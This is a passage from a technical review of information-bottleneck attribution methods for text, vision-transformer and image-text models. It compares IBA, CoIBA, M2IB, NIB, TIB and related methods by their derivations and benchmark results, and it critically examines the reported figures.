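Zhang and colleagues show a review that praises a film's songs and cameos. IBA gave high scores to nearly every word in it, while integrated gradients, LIME and their own method, InputIBA, picked out words that matter to the verdict. They explain that IBA relies on positions in the hidden layer corresponding to positions in the input, which they don't in a recurrent network, because the hidden state after each word summarises all the words up to that point.

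InputIBA avoids the problem because its final mask applies to the input vectors, where each position still represents one word.

IBA's result may be partly due to a low learning rate, not just to mixing. The paper gives a rate of 0.00005 for the hidden bottleneck in the LSTM, compared with 1 for images. If the mask parameters started at 5 as usual, 10 updates at that rate would barely change them, and all words would keep their high initial scores whatever the architecture. The figure may be a misprint, since it is also the learning rate for InputIBA's adversarial stage on photographs. InputIBA builds on the hidden mask, and its selective map suggests that the mask did remove something. Running IBA again with a higher learning rate would show whether the low rate contributed to the result.

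For the wider comparison, Zhang and colleagues adapted sensitivity-n to texts of different lengths by altering a fixed percentage of the words instead of a fixed number. InputIBA's scores had the highest correlation with the change in output when the test altered less than half of a review, and LIME also did well. In the insertion and deletion tests, Zhang and colleagues replaced tokens in groups of 10 with a placeholder for unknown words. InputIBA did well on these tests too, as did integrated gradients, which had not done well on photographs. The paper shows these text results only as curves, so the size of InputIBA's lead is unclear.

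### Generative language models

Generative models such as GPT write text one token at a time, and each token is a separate prediction based on everything before it. Nobody appears to have published an application of IBA to such a model. Recent work uses information bottlenecks to train generative models instead of explaining them. *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck* (2025) adds a bottleneck term to the training of models that reason in text. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow* (2025) adds noise to the visual input of a text generator so that it describes fewer things that aren't in the picture. *TIB* (2026) continues the work on IBA, but for CLIP, which matches images with captions and doesn't write text.

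The amount of computation is one likely obstacle. Explaining every token of a 200-token answer would take 200 masks and 20,000 noisy samples, although a user could instead fit one mask for the whole answer. Another likely obstacle is that information from different tokens mixes as it passes through the layers, and generative models often have 30 or more.

Attribution is also harder because many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a prompt gives the lengths of three field goals, and the model first writes "the shortest was 21 yards" and then answers "21". A method that keeps the written reasoning fixed may attribute the answer only to that sentence, because it already contains the information needed from the prompt. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about images, therefore estimates how much each token contributes to each later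 one, so that it can count evidence that reaches the answer through intermediate tokens as well as evidence used directly.

### Noise on one token at a time

*Noiser* is the method closest to IBA in its use of noise, which it adds to the input vectors before the model mixes them. Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) were concerned that deleting a word can produce a text unlike any the model was trained on, so they limit the strength of the noise.

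The method first searches, one token at a time, for the largest amount of noise that leaves the model's most likely next token unchanged. It then adds the smallest of these amounts to each token separately. A token's score is the resulting drop in the probability of the original prediction.

Noiser therefore resembles occlusion, except that it slightly disturbs a word instead of removing it. Like occlusion, it may give two words low scores when either one alone would be enough for the prediction.

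Ghasemi Madani and colleagues tested six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on three tasks. In Known, the model has to recall facts, such as the sport LeBron James plays. In LongRA, it has to connect related words, such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", across an irrelevant sentence. In WikiBio, it has to continue a biography. The faithfulness test hides part of each token's vector, with the hidden share either rising or falling with the token's score. The reported value is the logarithm of the result relative to random scores, so zero is no better than chance. The table gives averages over the six models. Input × gradient multiplies each input vector by its gradient.

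| Method | Known | LongRA | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| Input × gradient | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.48 | 1.54 |
| Last-layer attention | −0.04 | 0.47 | 0.26 |

Noiser has the highest score for every model on every task. Part of its lead may come from the test, which disturbs token vectors only partly, much as Noiser does. In the LongRA column, eight of the nine competing methods each have the same score, to the fourth decimal, for two Gemma models of different sizes, which is probably a copying error.

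The exact limit on the noise matters less than the paper suggests. A simpler rule that sets the noise by the size of the model's vectors averaged 1.72 on Known and did better than the standard rule on both Gemma models. Even noise of random strength averaged 1.21, about twice the score of the best gradient method.

In another test, a larger language model had to guess the original answer from only the highest-scoring half of the words. It succeeded for 51% of the prompts with occlusion, 45% with Noiser and 20% with integrated gradients. Noiser therefore keeps its lead over integrated gradients on this test but loses its lead over occlusion. The test measures whether the selected words are informative to the larger model, which may use different words from the model under study.

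### Bits without a mask

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, measure a word's importance as information without adding any noise. The score of word i is

a_i = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with word i unknown) ]

The denominator averages the response's probability over every word that could appear at position i, weighted by each word's probability under the model given the rest of the prompt. If a response has a probability of 80% with the actual word and 10% when the word is unknown, the word scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Averaged over possible words and responses, the score is the mutual information between the word and the response, given the rest of the prompt.

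These bits have a clearer meaning than IBA's, which measure how much of a layer's signal a position passes on. The score can also be negative if a word makes the response less likely. But a predictable word scores near zero. After "LeBron", a model fills in "James", so leaving that word unspecified hardly changes the answer, even if the model relies on the name. Shilpika and colleagues tested eight models on only seven prompts.

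### Weighting the attention heads

Attention weights show how strongly a language model draws on each earlier token when it writes the next one, so they can be read as an attribution. However, a large model has hundreds of attention heads, which are separate attention calculations in each layer, and many of them have little to do with the answer. Averaging the weights over all heads works for some models and fails for others.

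Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn how much each head should count. Their method, AT2, gives a word or sentence s the score

a(s) = Σ_{l,h} θ_{l,h} · A_{l,h}(s)

where A_{l,h}(s) is the attention that head h in layer l pays to s while the model writes the response, and θ_{l,h} is the head's learned coefficient. To find the coefficients, they repeatedly remove a random half of the tokens and measure the change in the probability of the response. They then choose the coefficients whose scores best predict these changes. They do this once for each model, with 32 removals for each of 2,000 examples.

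Attention weights in late layers have the same mixing problem as IBA on BERT, since they also refer to positions. AT2 can compensate because it learns from the effect of removing the tokens themselves. Removing a token blocks attention to it in all layers, so its information can't reach other positions. If a head's weights don't match the effect of removing the tokens, AT2 gives the head a small coefficient.

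Random removal also gives redundant evidence a share of the credit. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the model needs only one. Removing one matters only when the other is missing, which is half the time, so the best linear prediction gives each sentence half the credit. Integrated gradients give the same answer in the earlier OR example.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested two models on questions and summaries based on a given text, and a third on its own written reasoning. AT2 consistently did better than averaging attention or using a gradient method, and about as well as fitting a linear model to many removals for each response. After training, computing the scores takes less than half as long as running the language model once and about an eighth as long as computing a gradient. Training AT2 takes 64,000 runs, but fitting a linear model takes at least 32 runs per response,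 so AT2 needs fewer runs in total after about 2,000 responses.

The comparison includes only one gradient method, which sums the absolute values of the gradients and so can't distinguish words that support the response from words that count against it. Integrated gradients might have done better.

The researchers used AT2 to find passages that seemed unimportant to the model's answer, removed them, and asked the question again. The answers improved, and they improved more than when the researchers chose the passages using average attention or 32 removals per question.

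### A learned mask over internal components

Matryoshka attribution is closest to IBA in its mathematics, but it scores parts of the model instead of words. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, want to know which attention heads or neurons a model needs for a task. They mix each component's activation R with its activation R′ for a different input:

Z = λR + (1 − λ)R′

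For example, the task may be to complete "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to" with "Mary". R′ then comes from the same sentence with other names. It replaces IBA's noise, with the advantage that the model actually computes it. Substituting R′ removes only what differs between the two inputs, so components that handle the grammar of both sentences may get a low score.

There is no information penalty and no β. Every training step instead draws a random budget B, and the mask values have to add up to it:

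λ_i = sigmoid(s_i + c), with c chosen so that Σ λ_i = B

Here s_i is the learned score of component i. If three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives mask values of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. A larger budget raises every value without changing the order. One training run therefore gives a single ranking that holds for all budgets, whereas an IBA mask fits only one value of β.

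Arora and colleagues also prove a close relation to integrated gradients. At the start of training, all scores are zero, so all mask values are equal and every activation lies the same fraction of the way from R′ to R. Drawing the budget at random therefore gives a random point on the straight path between them. On average, a single plain gradient step then produces the scores of integrated gradients, apart from a constant shift. With further training, the mask can leave the straight path and reflect how components work together.

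On a public benchmark for locating such components, the method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. The benchmark keeps only the highest-ranked components, measures the model's preference for the right answer over the alternative relative to the intact model, and averages the result over different numbers of components. A selection that reproduced the full model's preference at every size would score about 1, so the components selected by this method produce a much stronger preference for the right answer than the whole model does. IBA's masks also tend to strengthen the prediction they are meant to explain.

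Arora and colleagues recognise this weakness and add a measure that counts only how often the right answer stays ahead and gives more weight to small selections. On this measure, their method beats integrated gradients for some component types and falls slightly behind for others. Drawing small budgets more often during training can put it ahead of integrated gradients, but this lowers its benchmark score.

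## Vision transformers: one mask shared across layers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels each. At that size, a 224 × 224 image becomes 196 patches. The model turns each patch into a vector and processes the vectors in a series of layers, much as BERT processes words.

As in BERT, attention mixes information between positions in every layer, so an IBA map may depend heavily on which layer holds the bottleneck. To measure this dependence, Hong, Kim and colleagues ran IBA layer by layer in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (2025).

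### Different layers, different maps

In a photograph of a cannon, IBA marked the barrel at the second layer, the top of the wheels at the fifth and the bottom of the wheels at the eighth. In a photograph labelled "racket", the map from an early layer marked the person holding the racket, while maps from deeper layers concentrated on the racket. Maps were less similar, as measured by SSIM, the further apart their layers were. Random variation between runs can't explain this, because it would affect neighbouring and distant layers alike.

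Hong and colleagues also recorded which layer gave the best insertion and deletion scores for each image. Each layer was best for roughly the same number of images. This is weaker evidence that the layers disagree, because chance would produce a similar spread if all layers gave equally good maps.

One remedy is to run IBA at every layer and average the maps. This improved the overall insertion and deletion scores, but the gain came only from images that the model classified with high confidence. Running IBA at every layer also multiplies the computation, and it never tests the combined mask, because IBA fits each layer's mask with no noise in the other layers.

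Attention-based attribution methods have a similar difficulty on ViTs. *SkipPLUS* (2024) traces their limitations to how they combine information across layers, some of which are noisy.

### One mask for many layers

Hong and colleagues' method, CoIBA, fits a single mask for a range of layers. The range is layers 4 to 12 in ViT-B, which has 12 layers, and layers 8 to 24 in ViT-L, which has 24.

Each patch has one mask value λ, which applies to all chosen layers and all channels. ViT-B has 196 patches, so the mask has 196 values. Ordinary IBA at one layer of the same network fits about 150,000 values, because it fits a separate one for each of a patch's 768 channels.

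CoIBA adds noise in each chosen layer in turn:

Z_l = λR′_l + (1 − λ)ε_l

Here R′_l is the activation that layer l computes from Z_{l−1}, the output of the previous bottleneck. At the first bottleneck, R′₁ is the original activation R₁. The noise ε_l has the same mean and variance as that layer's activations without added noise. If every layer copied its input unchanged, a patch with λ = 0.9 would keep 43% of its signal after eight bottlenecks.

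The objective is to maximise

I(Z_L;Y) − (1/L) Σ_l β_l I(Z_{l−1};Z_l), with Z₀ = R₁

The first term is the information that the last of the L bottlenecks holds about the label, which CoIBA preserves by minimising cross-entropy. The second is the average information passed between successive bottlenecks. Because the amount of information differs between layers, each one would need its own weight β_l, and finding good values would take a long search. Hong and colleagues avoid the search with a bound:

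I(R₁;Z₁) ≥ (1/L) Σ_l I(Z_{l−1};Z_l)

If the first bottleneck passes on at least as much information as the average, penalising that information limits the average too. The final objective is therefore I(Z_L;Y) − β I(R₁;Z₁), with a single β. The rest of the procedure follows IBA.

Repeated noise doesn't always reduce the information from one bottleneck to the next, although Hong and colleagues justify the bound by stating that it does. Further processing of Z₁ can't add information about R₁, but I(Z₁;Z₂) measures information about Z₁, which includes the noise from the first bottleneck.

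Two activations that always have the same value provide a counterexample. With λ = 0.5 and separate noise added to each, the first bottleneck passes on 0.79 bits. If the next layer restores both values to their normal variance, as a transformer's normalisation step roughly does, the second bottleneck passes on 0.95 bits, but some of that information is about the first bottleneck's noise. The average is 0.87 bits, which is above the supposed limit.

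The method can work without the bound, because a penalty that lowers λ in the first layer also lowers it in all the others. On Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, penalising only the first layer gave better results on ROAD than penalising every layer. It also produced maps that were more like the single-layer maps.

### Recovering evidence that one layer drops

Suppose a classifier uses the cannon's wheels in layer 5 and copies the relevant information to another position. A mask fitted only to layer 8 can discard the wheels' positions, because the prediction no longer depends on them there. A shared mask would also remove them from layer 5 and harm the prediction, so CoIBA tends to keep a patch if any of the chosen layers needs it. Khakzar and colleagues' multi-layer IBA for chest X-rays is stricter, since it keeps only regions marked at every depth.

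Sharing doesn't remove the problem of redundant evidence, so CoIBA can still discard one of two locomotives.

The information passing through the first bottleneck rises as CoIBA covers more layers. Hong and colleagues interpret this as CoIBA recovering evidence which a single layer would have over-compressed. However, a signal needs a higher λ to survive more rounds of noise, so the information could rise even if the same patches remained important.

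### Are discarded patches unnecessary in every layer?

Hong and colleagues claim that the activations CoIBA discards are unnecessary in every chosen layer. This holds for positions with λ = 0, under the same conditions as for IBA's zero scores. Noise replaces the bottlenecks' input at such a position in all the chosen layers at once, which is a stricter test than running IBA separately at each layer. The claim doesn't depend on the disputed bound.

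The shared mask applies to positions, and only from the first bottleneck onwards. As with words in BERT, a zero score therefore doesn't prove that the network can do without the patch's pixels.

Where the noise is added within a layer also matters. Hong and colleagues add it at the normalisation step just before attention. In a standard ViT, a skip connection carries each patch's vector past this step unchanged. Noise in only one layer would stop other positions from receiving the patch's information there, but they could still receive it in the next layer. Adding bottlenecks to all later layers prevents this.

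This may explain why the last layers matter so much. For images on which ViT-B's confidence was below 20%, the insertion area minus the deletion area was 0.089 with bottlenecks in layers 4 to 6, 0.145 with layers 4 to 10 and 0.231 with layers 4 to 12. With layers 8 to 12, it was 0.139.

Whether the prediction survives the mask depends heavily on β. Hong and colleagues measured accuracy separately for images that ViT-B had originally classified correctly and incorrectly:

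| β | Originally correct | Originally incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 98.8% | 88.8% |
| 10 | 15.2% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 0.6% |

They recommend β = 1, although their table of settings lists 10. At 10, the masks destroy most predictions, so their zeros prove little.

As with IBA, the masks correct most of the classifier's mistakes. CoIBA can't do this by selecting favourable channels within a patch, because all channels in a patch share one mask value. It is therefore more plausible that accuracy rises because the mask removes regions that support other classes. But 196 adjustable values may still be enough to steer a network towards a chosen class.

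### Insertion, deletion and ROAD

Hong and colleagues compared CoIBA with IBA and five other methods on 6,000 ImageNet photographs. The strongest competing method on ViT-B was *Beyond Intuition*, a 2022 method that estimates how much each patch contributes through the attention layers. The table gives the insertion area minus the deletion area. For ROAD, it gives the score when the least relevant pixels are removed first minus the score when the most relevant are removed first. Higher is better for both. The DeiT models are ViTs trained with different procedures.

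| Model | IBA | Beyond Intuition | CoIBA | IBA, ROAD | Beyond Intuition, ROAD | CoIBA, ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.418 | 0.445 | 0.496 | 0.478 | 0.505 | 0.571 |
| ViT-L | 0.340 | 0.376 | 0.457 | 0.364 | 0.412 | 0.529 |
| DeiT-B | 0.362 | 0.344 | 0.422 | 0.459 | 0.447 | 0.555 |
| DeiT3-L | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.496 | 0.517 | 0.511 | 0.611 |
| Swin-B | 0.348 | 0.267 | 0.377 | – | – | – |

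CoIBA came first on both insertion and deletion for all ten models in the main comparison, and in both removal orders of ROAD for all five models tested. Such a consistent lead is unlikely to be chance, but sharing the mask across layers may not explain all of it.

IBA's bottleneck stayed at the sixth layer, even in the 24-layer ViT-L, whereas Hong and colleagues chose CoIBA's layers using insertion and deletion scores. Giving all channels of a patch the same mask value also improved ordinary IBA on uncertain images. Where the noise was added within each layer also had a large effect. CoIBA scored 0.497 on ViT-B with the noise before attention but 0.419 with it before the feed-forward step, almost the same as IBA. However, a mask shared across layers beat separate masks for each layer on ROAD, which is the most direct evidence for sharing.

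Removal tests have a weakness here, because they can rank attribution methods differently depending on what replaces the removed pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found this in deletion tests of more than 15 methods on ResNet-50, and saw the same instability on a ViT. The insertion ranking was more stable, but 80% of the methods' insertion score came from images far from the network's normal data.

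They also prove that the effect occurs in a linear model. Integrated gradients and occlusion are among the optimal methods for deletion if the test replaces removed pixels with zeros, but the plain gradient is optimal if it adds uniform noise instead. Hong and colleagues used only zeros for deletion and only a blurred image for insertion. ROAD fills in the removed pixels in a third way, and CoIBA ranks first on it, so its lead is less likely to depend on one choice of replacement.

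### Uncertain images

CoIBA also performed best at every level of the model's confidence, including on images the model was uncertain about, where averaging IBA maps had not helped. It was also best on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, two collections with many difficult images.

On images where ViT-B gave the class less than 20% probability, CoIBA's insertion area was 0.244, so some of the partly restored images must have scored higher than the complete photograph. The maps score well on these images partly because they rank evidence against the class last, so they don't explain why the network was uncertain.

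### Localisation, cost and resolution

Results for locating objects are mixed. On the effective heat ratio, which Zhang and colleagues introduced with InputIBA, CoIBA scored lower than IBA on ViT-B (0.248 versus 0.297) but higher on DeiT-B (0.269 versus 0.235). On sensitivity-n, CoIBA did best once the test removed more than about 1,000 pixels, but all the correlations on ViT-B were only a few hundredths.

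CoIBA takes 0.062 seconds to compute a map for ViT-B, compared with 0.060 for IBA, so it is much faster than running IBA at each layer. The user still has to choose β and the first and last layers. Hong and colleagues found that a β above 1 removes relevant information and a β below 1 makes the maps less faithful.

The map also has only one score per 256-pixel patch. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, point out that enlarging such maps makes them imprecise. They instead train a second network to predict a score for every pixel, training it on smooth versions of the insertion and deletion tests. This gives sharper maps, but good results on those two tests are less informative because the network was trained to do well on them.

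### FunnyBirds

Test images with removable parts avoid some of the problems with damaged photographs. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Researchers can render the same bird without its beak, for example, and measure how much the class score drops. Because the network is also trained on birds with missing parts, such images are familiar to it.

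The test measures three properties. Completeness is high if the map marks the parts sufficient for the prediction and leaves out irrelevant ones. Correctness is the correlation between a part's attribution and the drop in the score when that part is missing. Contrastivity measures whether maps for different classes mark the parts specific to each class.

The table shows Hong and colleagues' results, where the maximum score is 100. The completeness column combines four tests using the weights that reproduce the published averages. IIA extends integrated gradients to inner layers, and transformer LRP adapts LRP to attention.

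| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoIBA | 92.2 | 79.0 | 98.2 | 89.8 |
| IIA | 89.5 | 76.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 |
| Transformer LRP | 90.1 | 73.9 | 95.8 | 86.6 |
| Beyond Intuition | 85.0 | 75.8 | 92.9 | 84.5 |
| IBA | 93.9 | 76.9 | 71.7 | 80.8 |

The paper's detailed table lists an average of 84.1 for IIA, but the separate scores average 88.2, which is consistent with the paper's figure. CoIBA's lead over IIA is therefore small.

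CoIBA improves on IBA almost entirely in contrastivity. This may be because its mask has no separate channel values, so it can't keep a part of the bird while letting through only the channels that favour another class. IBA is still better on completeness, so sharing the mask across layers didn't help find all the relevant parts of these birds.

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their "ground truth" for correctness is an approximation because it treats the network as if it processed each part separately.

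### A transformer trained with bottlenecks

CoIBA adds noise to many layers of a network that was trained without it. In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, Murphy (2026) argues that this raises doubts about the faithfulness of all bottlenecks added after training, and instead trains a vision transformer with bottlenecks from the start.

The network is a small ViT with 12 layers and three attention heads per layer. Patches exchange information only through attention, so Murphy places a bottleneck on the output of each of the 36 heads, before the network adds it to a patch's vector. An encoder turns the output into a noisy message, and a decoder turns the message back into an update. The loss is the usual cross-entropy plus β times the sum of the KL divergences between the messages and a standard Gaussian. If a head's messages to every patch are drawn from that same Gaussian,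 they carry no information and add no penalty.

Murphy trained separate models at different values of β on 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracy was 69.2% without attention, when each patch contributes evidence independently, and 78.2% for an ordinary ViT. With about one nat of information for every ten patches, accuracy was one or two percentage points higher than without attention. About one nat per patch added roughly two more points.

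At β = 10, only one of the 36 heads sent information, and 99% of patches received less than 0.5 nats. Four heads were active at β = 4 and 14 at β = 1. The information a patch received from the single head at β = 10 seemed to indicate whether similar patches occurred elsewhere in the image. To check this, Murphy copied a patch to 4, 16 or 64 other places. The more copies he added, the further the head's message shifted in the same direction. Models trained from two other random starting points also had a head that appeared to respond to repetition.

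A mask added after training can find patches that the network doesn't need, but it can't show which communication a network learns when training penalizes sending information. In Murphy's models, the noise is part of normal operation, so the KL values bound the information that the heads send when the model classifies an image. They also show which head sends it, which a mask with one value per patch can't do.

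These values measure communication between patches, so a patch that provides strong evidence by itself may have a low value. Murphy's approach also can't explain a classifier already trained without bottlenecks. It requires a new network for every β, and even with no penalty, the version with bottlenecks was up to about one percentage point less accurate than the ordinary ViT. Murphy tested only a small architecture, and single heads became harder to interpret as more were active.

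## Image-text models: a bottleneck without class labels

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, measures how well a picture and a text match. An image encoder and a text encoder turn them into two vectors of the same dimension. OpenAI trained the encoders on 400 million captioned images to give matching pairs more similar vectors than mismatched ones. The output for a pair is the cosine similarity S of its two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

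CLIP can compare a photograph of a locomotive with any sentence, so it has no fixed list of classes, and there is no class label to use as the target in IBA's cross-entropy term. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) introduces M2IB, a method that uses the other half of the image-text pair as the target. A mask on the image encoder must keep the features that agree with the caption's vector, and a mask on the text encoder must keep those that agree with the image's vector.

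### From cross-entropy to similarity

For the image, M2IB maximises

I(Z;E) − β I(Z;X)

where X is the image, Z is the bottleneck variable in a layer of the image encoder, and E is the caption's vector. Swapping the roles of image and caption gives the objective for the text.

The first term is too hard to compute, so Wang and colleagues assume that E, given Z, follows a Gaussian with variance 1. Its centre is g(Z), the vector that the rest of the image encoder computes from Z. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of the caption's vector is then −½‖E − g(Z)‖². CLIP scales both vectors to length 1, which makes the squared distance 2 − 2S, so the expression simplifies to S − 1. Maximising it means maximising the similarity, and the loss becomes

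L = −S(g(Z), E) + β L_I

M2IB fits the two masks separately, with the same procedure and scoring as the Per-Sample Bottleneck. The version of CLIP that Wang and colleagues tested cuts a 224 × 224 image into 49 patches, so the image map starts as a 7 × 7 grid. The text map has one score per token.

M2IB uses simpler noise than IBA, with a mean of zero and a variance σ² that the user chooses, and compares Z with a standard Gaussian. This avoids measuring activations on thousands of sample images but loosens the bound on the information. For example, a feature that equals 5 in every photograph provides no information about any of them, yet M2IB gives it a score of about 5 bits at λ = 0.5 and σ = 1. IBA would centre the noise on 5 and give the feature a score of 0.46 bits.

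### Web captions and chest X-rays

Wang and colleagues tested M2IB on 2,000 image-text pairs from Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned web images, and 500 pairs from MS-CXR, which contains chest X-rays with descriptions of the findings. For the X-rays, they used a CLIP model further trained on radiology data. They compared M2IB with other methods, including KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from many altered inputs, and a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that follows relevance through a transformer's attention layers.

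One test multiplies the image by its map, or keeps only the highest-scoring half of the tokens, and then recomputes the similarity. The first four columns of the table give the percentage of pairs whose similarity rose. The last column gives the overlap between the X-ray maps and boxes around the findings, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Method | Web images | Web captions | X-ray images | X-ray texts | Overlap with boxes |
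|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 17.8 | 29.7 | 12.6 | 36.2 | 5.6 |
| Gradient | 23.0 | 39.0 | 35.1 | 18.9 | 21.6 |
| KernelSHAP | 25.2 | 46.9 | 10.2 | 34.1 | 7.8 |
| RISE | 35.7 | 38.3 | 7.3 | 57.2 | 11.0 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 37.4 | 38.4 | 21.4 | 28.1 | 21.7 |
| M2IB | 41.6 | 38.6 | 45.9 | 35.5 | 22.6 |

M2IB scores best on images but not on text. Wang and colleagues explain that perturbation methods do well on short texts because they can try nearly every combination of words. However, perturbation methods need far more computation. RISE, one such method, took 7.8 seconds per image-text pair, compared with 1.2 for M2IB.

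The similarity test favours M2IB because it measures the quantity that M2IB maximises. Retraining is a more independent check. Wang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring parts of each image or text, trained CLIP further on what was left, and measured how much its loss on intact pairs increased. The increase was largest for M2IB with both kinds of image and both kinds of text. On X-ray images, it was 38.7%, against 25.5% for the next method. However, they had also used this test, on separate pairs, to choose M2IB's layer, β and σ² from 27 combinations.

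Replacing CLIP's weights with random ones changed the maps, as it should. In some photographs, M2IB marked only part of the sea or a bridge. Wang and colleagues think CLIP may rely on just a few patterns in these cases, and found that a smaller β enlarges the marked area.

In *Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution with Cross-Attention Guidance*, Bourigault, Bourigault and Mandic (2024) also adapt the target, using an attention module that reweights the caption's vector according to the image features in the bottleneck. They do the same in the other direction for text. On the X-rays, this raised the overlap with the boxes from 23.0% to 25.2%. The method seemed to help most with specialised vocabulary, and they suggest that plain M2IB may be preferable for common words.

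An adaptable target makes the map harder to interpret. The optimiser adjusts the attention module along with the mask, so the similarity can rise because the module has moved the caption's vector closer to the image's. The module isn't part of CLIP, so the map partly explains something the user added.

### A deterministic path instead of a search

In *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) object to M2IB's randomness and its dependence on β. As in the original method, the noise can lead the optimiser to a different mask in each run. They also object that the map can't show evidence against a match, because KL divergences are never negative, and that the scores don't directly measure a feature's effect on the similarity.

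Their own method, NIB, doesn't search for a mask. It starts from

Z = λR + ε, where ε ~ N(0, σ²)

with a single λ for the entire layer. Zhu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the information that Z keeps about the input, which is the average of λ²‖R‖²/(2σ²). The bound falls to zero as λ goes from 1 to 0, which they describe as narrowing the bottleneck. They then let σ² shrink towards zero, so that Z becomes λR and nothing random remains. Finally, they raise λ from 0 to 1 and divide the change in similarity among the activations:

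a_i = Σ_c R_{i,c} ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂Z_{i,c} dλ

Here i is the patch or token, c is the feature, and the slope is taken at Z = λR. The scores add up to the total change in S.

This formula is integrated gradients applied to an inner layer with a baseline of zero. The information-theoretic argument for it fails as the noise variance σ² approaches zero, because the bound grows without limit for every λ above zero, and damping alone removes no information. NIB is still a valid attribution method, but it doesn't restrict information, and its scores depend on the baseline and the path.

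Zhu and colleagues say that features which lower the similarity have a "negative property", and NIB gives them negative scores. In their example, a picture contains a dog and a cat, and the text refers to the dog. M2IB also marks the cat's face, but NIB doesn't. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to M2IB's non-negative scores, but that can't be the full explanation, because M2IB, like IBA, tends to discard opposing evidence anyway. The cat's face may also contain features, such as fur, that bring the picture closer to "dog". NIB adds up the features in each patch, so evidence for and against a match can cancel out.

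### How large are the gains?

Zhu and colleagues report average improvements of 9% for images, 58.83% for text and 63.95% for speed. By their tables, all three figures are relative to M2IB at β = 0.1. They also ran M2IB with other values of β, and the comparison changes considerably at β = 0.01. The table gives the average loss of similarity, in hundredths, when only the high-scoring parts remain, so lower is better. Flickr8k is a collection of captioned photographs.

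| Method | Images, Conceptual Captions | Images, ImageNet | Images, Flickr8k | Text, Conceptual Captions | Text, ImageNet | Text, Flickr8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2IB, β = 0.1 | 1.117 | 1.162 | 1.473 | 1.706 | 2.602 | 2.078 |
| M2IB, β = 0.01 | 0.874 | 0.835 | 1.254 | 0.978 | 1.190 | 1.179 |
| NIB | 0.944 | 0.901 | 1.450 | 0.271 | 0.419 | 0.456 |

At β = 0.01, M2IB beats NIB on images in all three datasets. Calculated as before, NIB's average gain of 9% on images becomes a loss of about 3%, and its gain on text falls to about 40%. This comparison somewhat favours M2IB, because β was chosen with knowledge of the test results. But it also confirms that M2IB is sensitive to β, as Zhu and colleagues claim.

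NIB's results also depend on its settings. Its loss of similarity for ImageNet texts was 0.42 with the bottleneck at layer 9 but 3.50 at layer 5. Increasing the number of steps used to approximate the integral from 5 to 20 raised the loss for Flickr8k texts from 0.38 to 0.83, even though more steps should make the scores more accurate. Part of NIB's advantage on text may therefore come from a rough approximation. Its gain in speed is clearer. NIB takes 64% less time per pair than M2IB because it needs about half as many passes through the model.

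### Captions that don't fit the image

M2IB treats the caption as the correct answer, but captions from the web often leave things out or describe something else. *TIB*, by Huang, Liu and Jiao, cites a finding that over half of the clips in a large video dataset didn't match their text. M2IB still searches such pairs for features that agree with the caption, and *TIB* calls the result a "forced explanation".

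The paper's theoretical argument treats a dataset as a mixture of matching and mismatched content, with a matching share φ:

I(Z;E) = φ I_match + (1 − φ) I_mismatch + I(Z;E;T)

T indicates which kind of content is present, and the last term measures how the link between Z and E depends on it. Maximising I(Z;E) therefore also rewards accidental links in mismatched content. But this applies to an average over many pairs. M2IB fits a new mask to each pair, so a bad caption elsewhere in the dataset can't affect it. For a mismatched pair, the problem is that the loss rewards agreement with the wrong text.

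The proposed method, also called TIB, replaces M2IB's fixed Gaussian variance of 1 with a variance σ² for each sample. A small network predicts it from the activations at the bottleneck. For vectors with d entries and length 1, the part of the loss that rewards agreement becomes

(d/2) ln σ² + (1 − S)/σ²

A larger σ² weakens the pressure to agree, while the logarithm keeps σ² from growing without limit. The loss is lowest at σ² = 2(1 − S)/d, so pairs with lower similarity get a higher variance. The effect may be modest. If a good caption had a similarity of 0.3 and a bad one 0.1, the pressure would be only 22% lower for the bad one.

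TIB also multiplies this part of the loss by σ^(2α), which it treats as a constant during optimisation to keep the updates stable. This factor counteracts the tempering and cancels it completely at α = 1. The learned σ also sets the strength of the noise in the bottleneck.

To test TIB, Huang, Liu and Jiao altered captions in existing datasets by deleting up to three details or replacing one with a wrong detail. The table gives the overlap between the maps and the correct objects in RefCOCO, a dataset of phrases that refer to particular objects in photographs, with 100 being a perfect match.

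| Caption | Grad-CAM | NIB | M2IB | TIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9 | 12.0 | 14.2 | 16.3 |
| Details missing | 7.4 | 9.7 | 11.8 | 14.2 |
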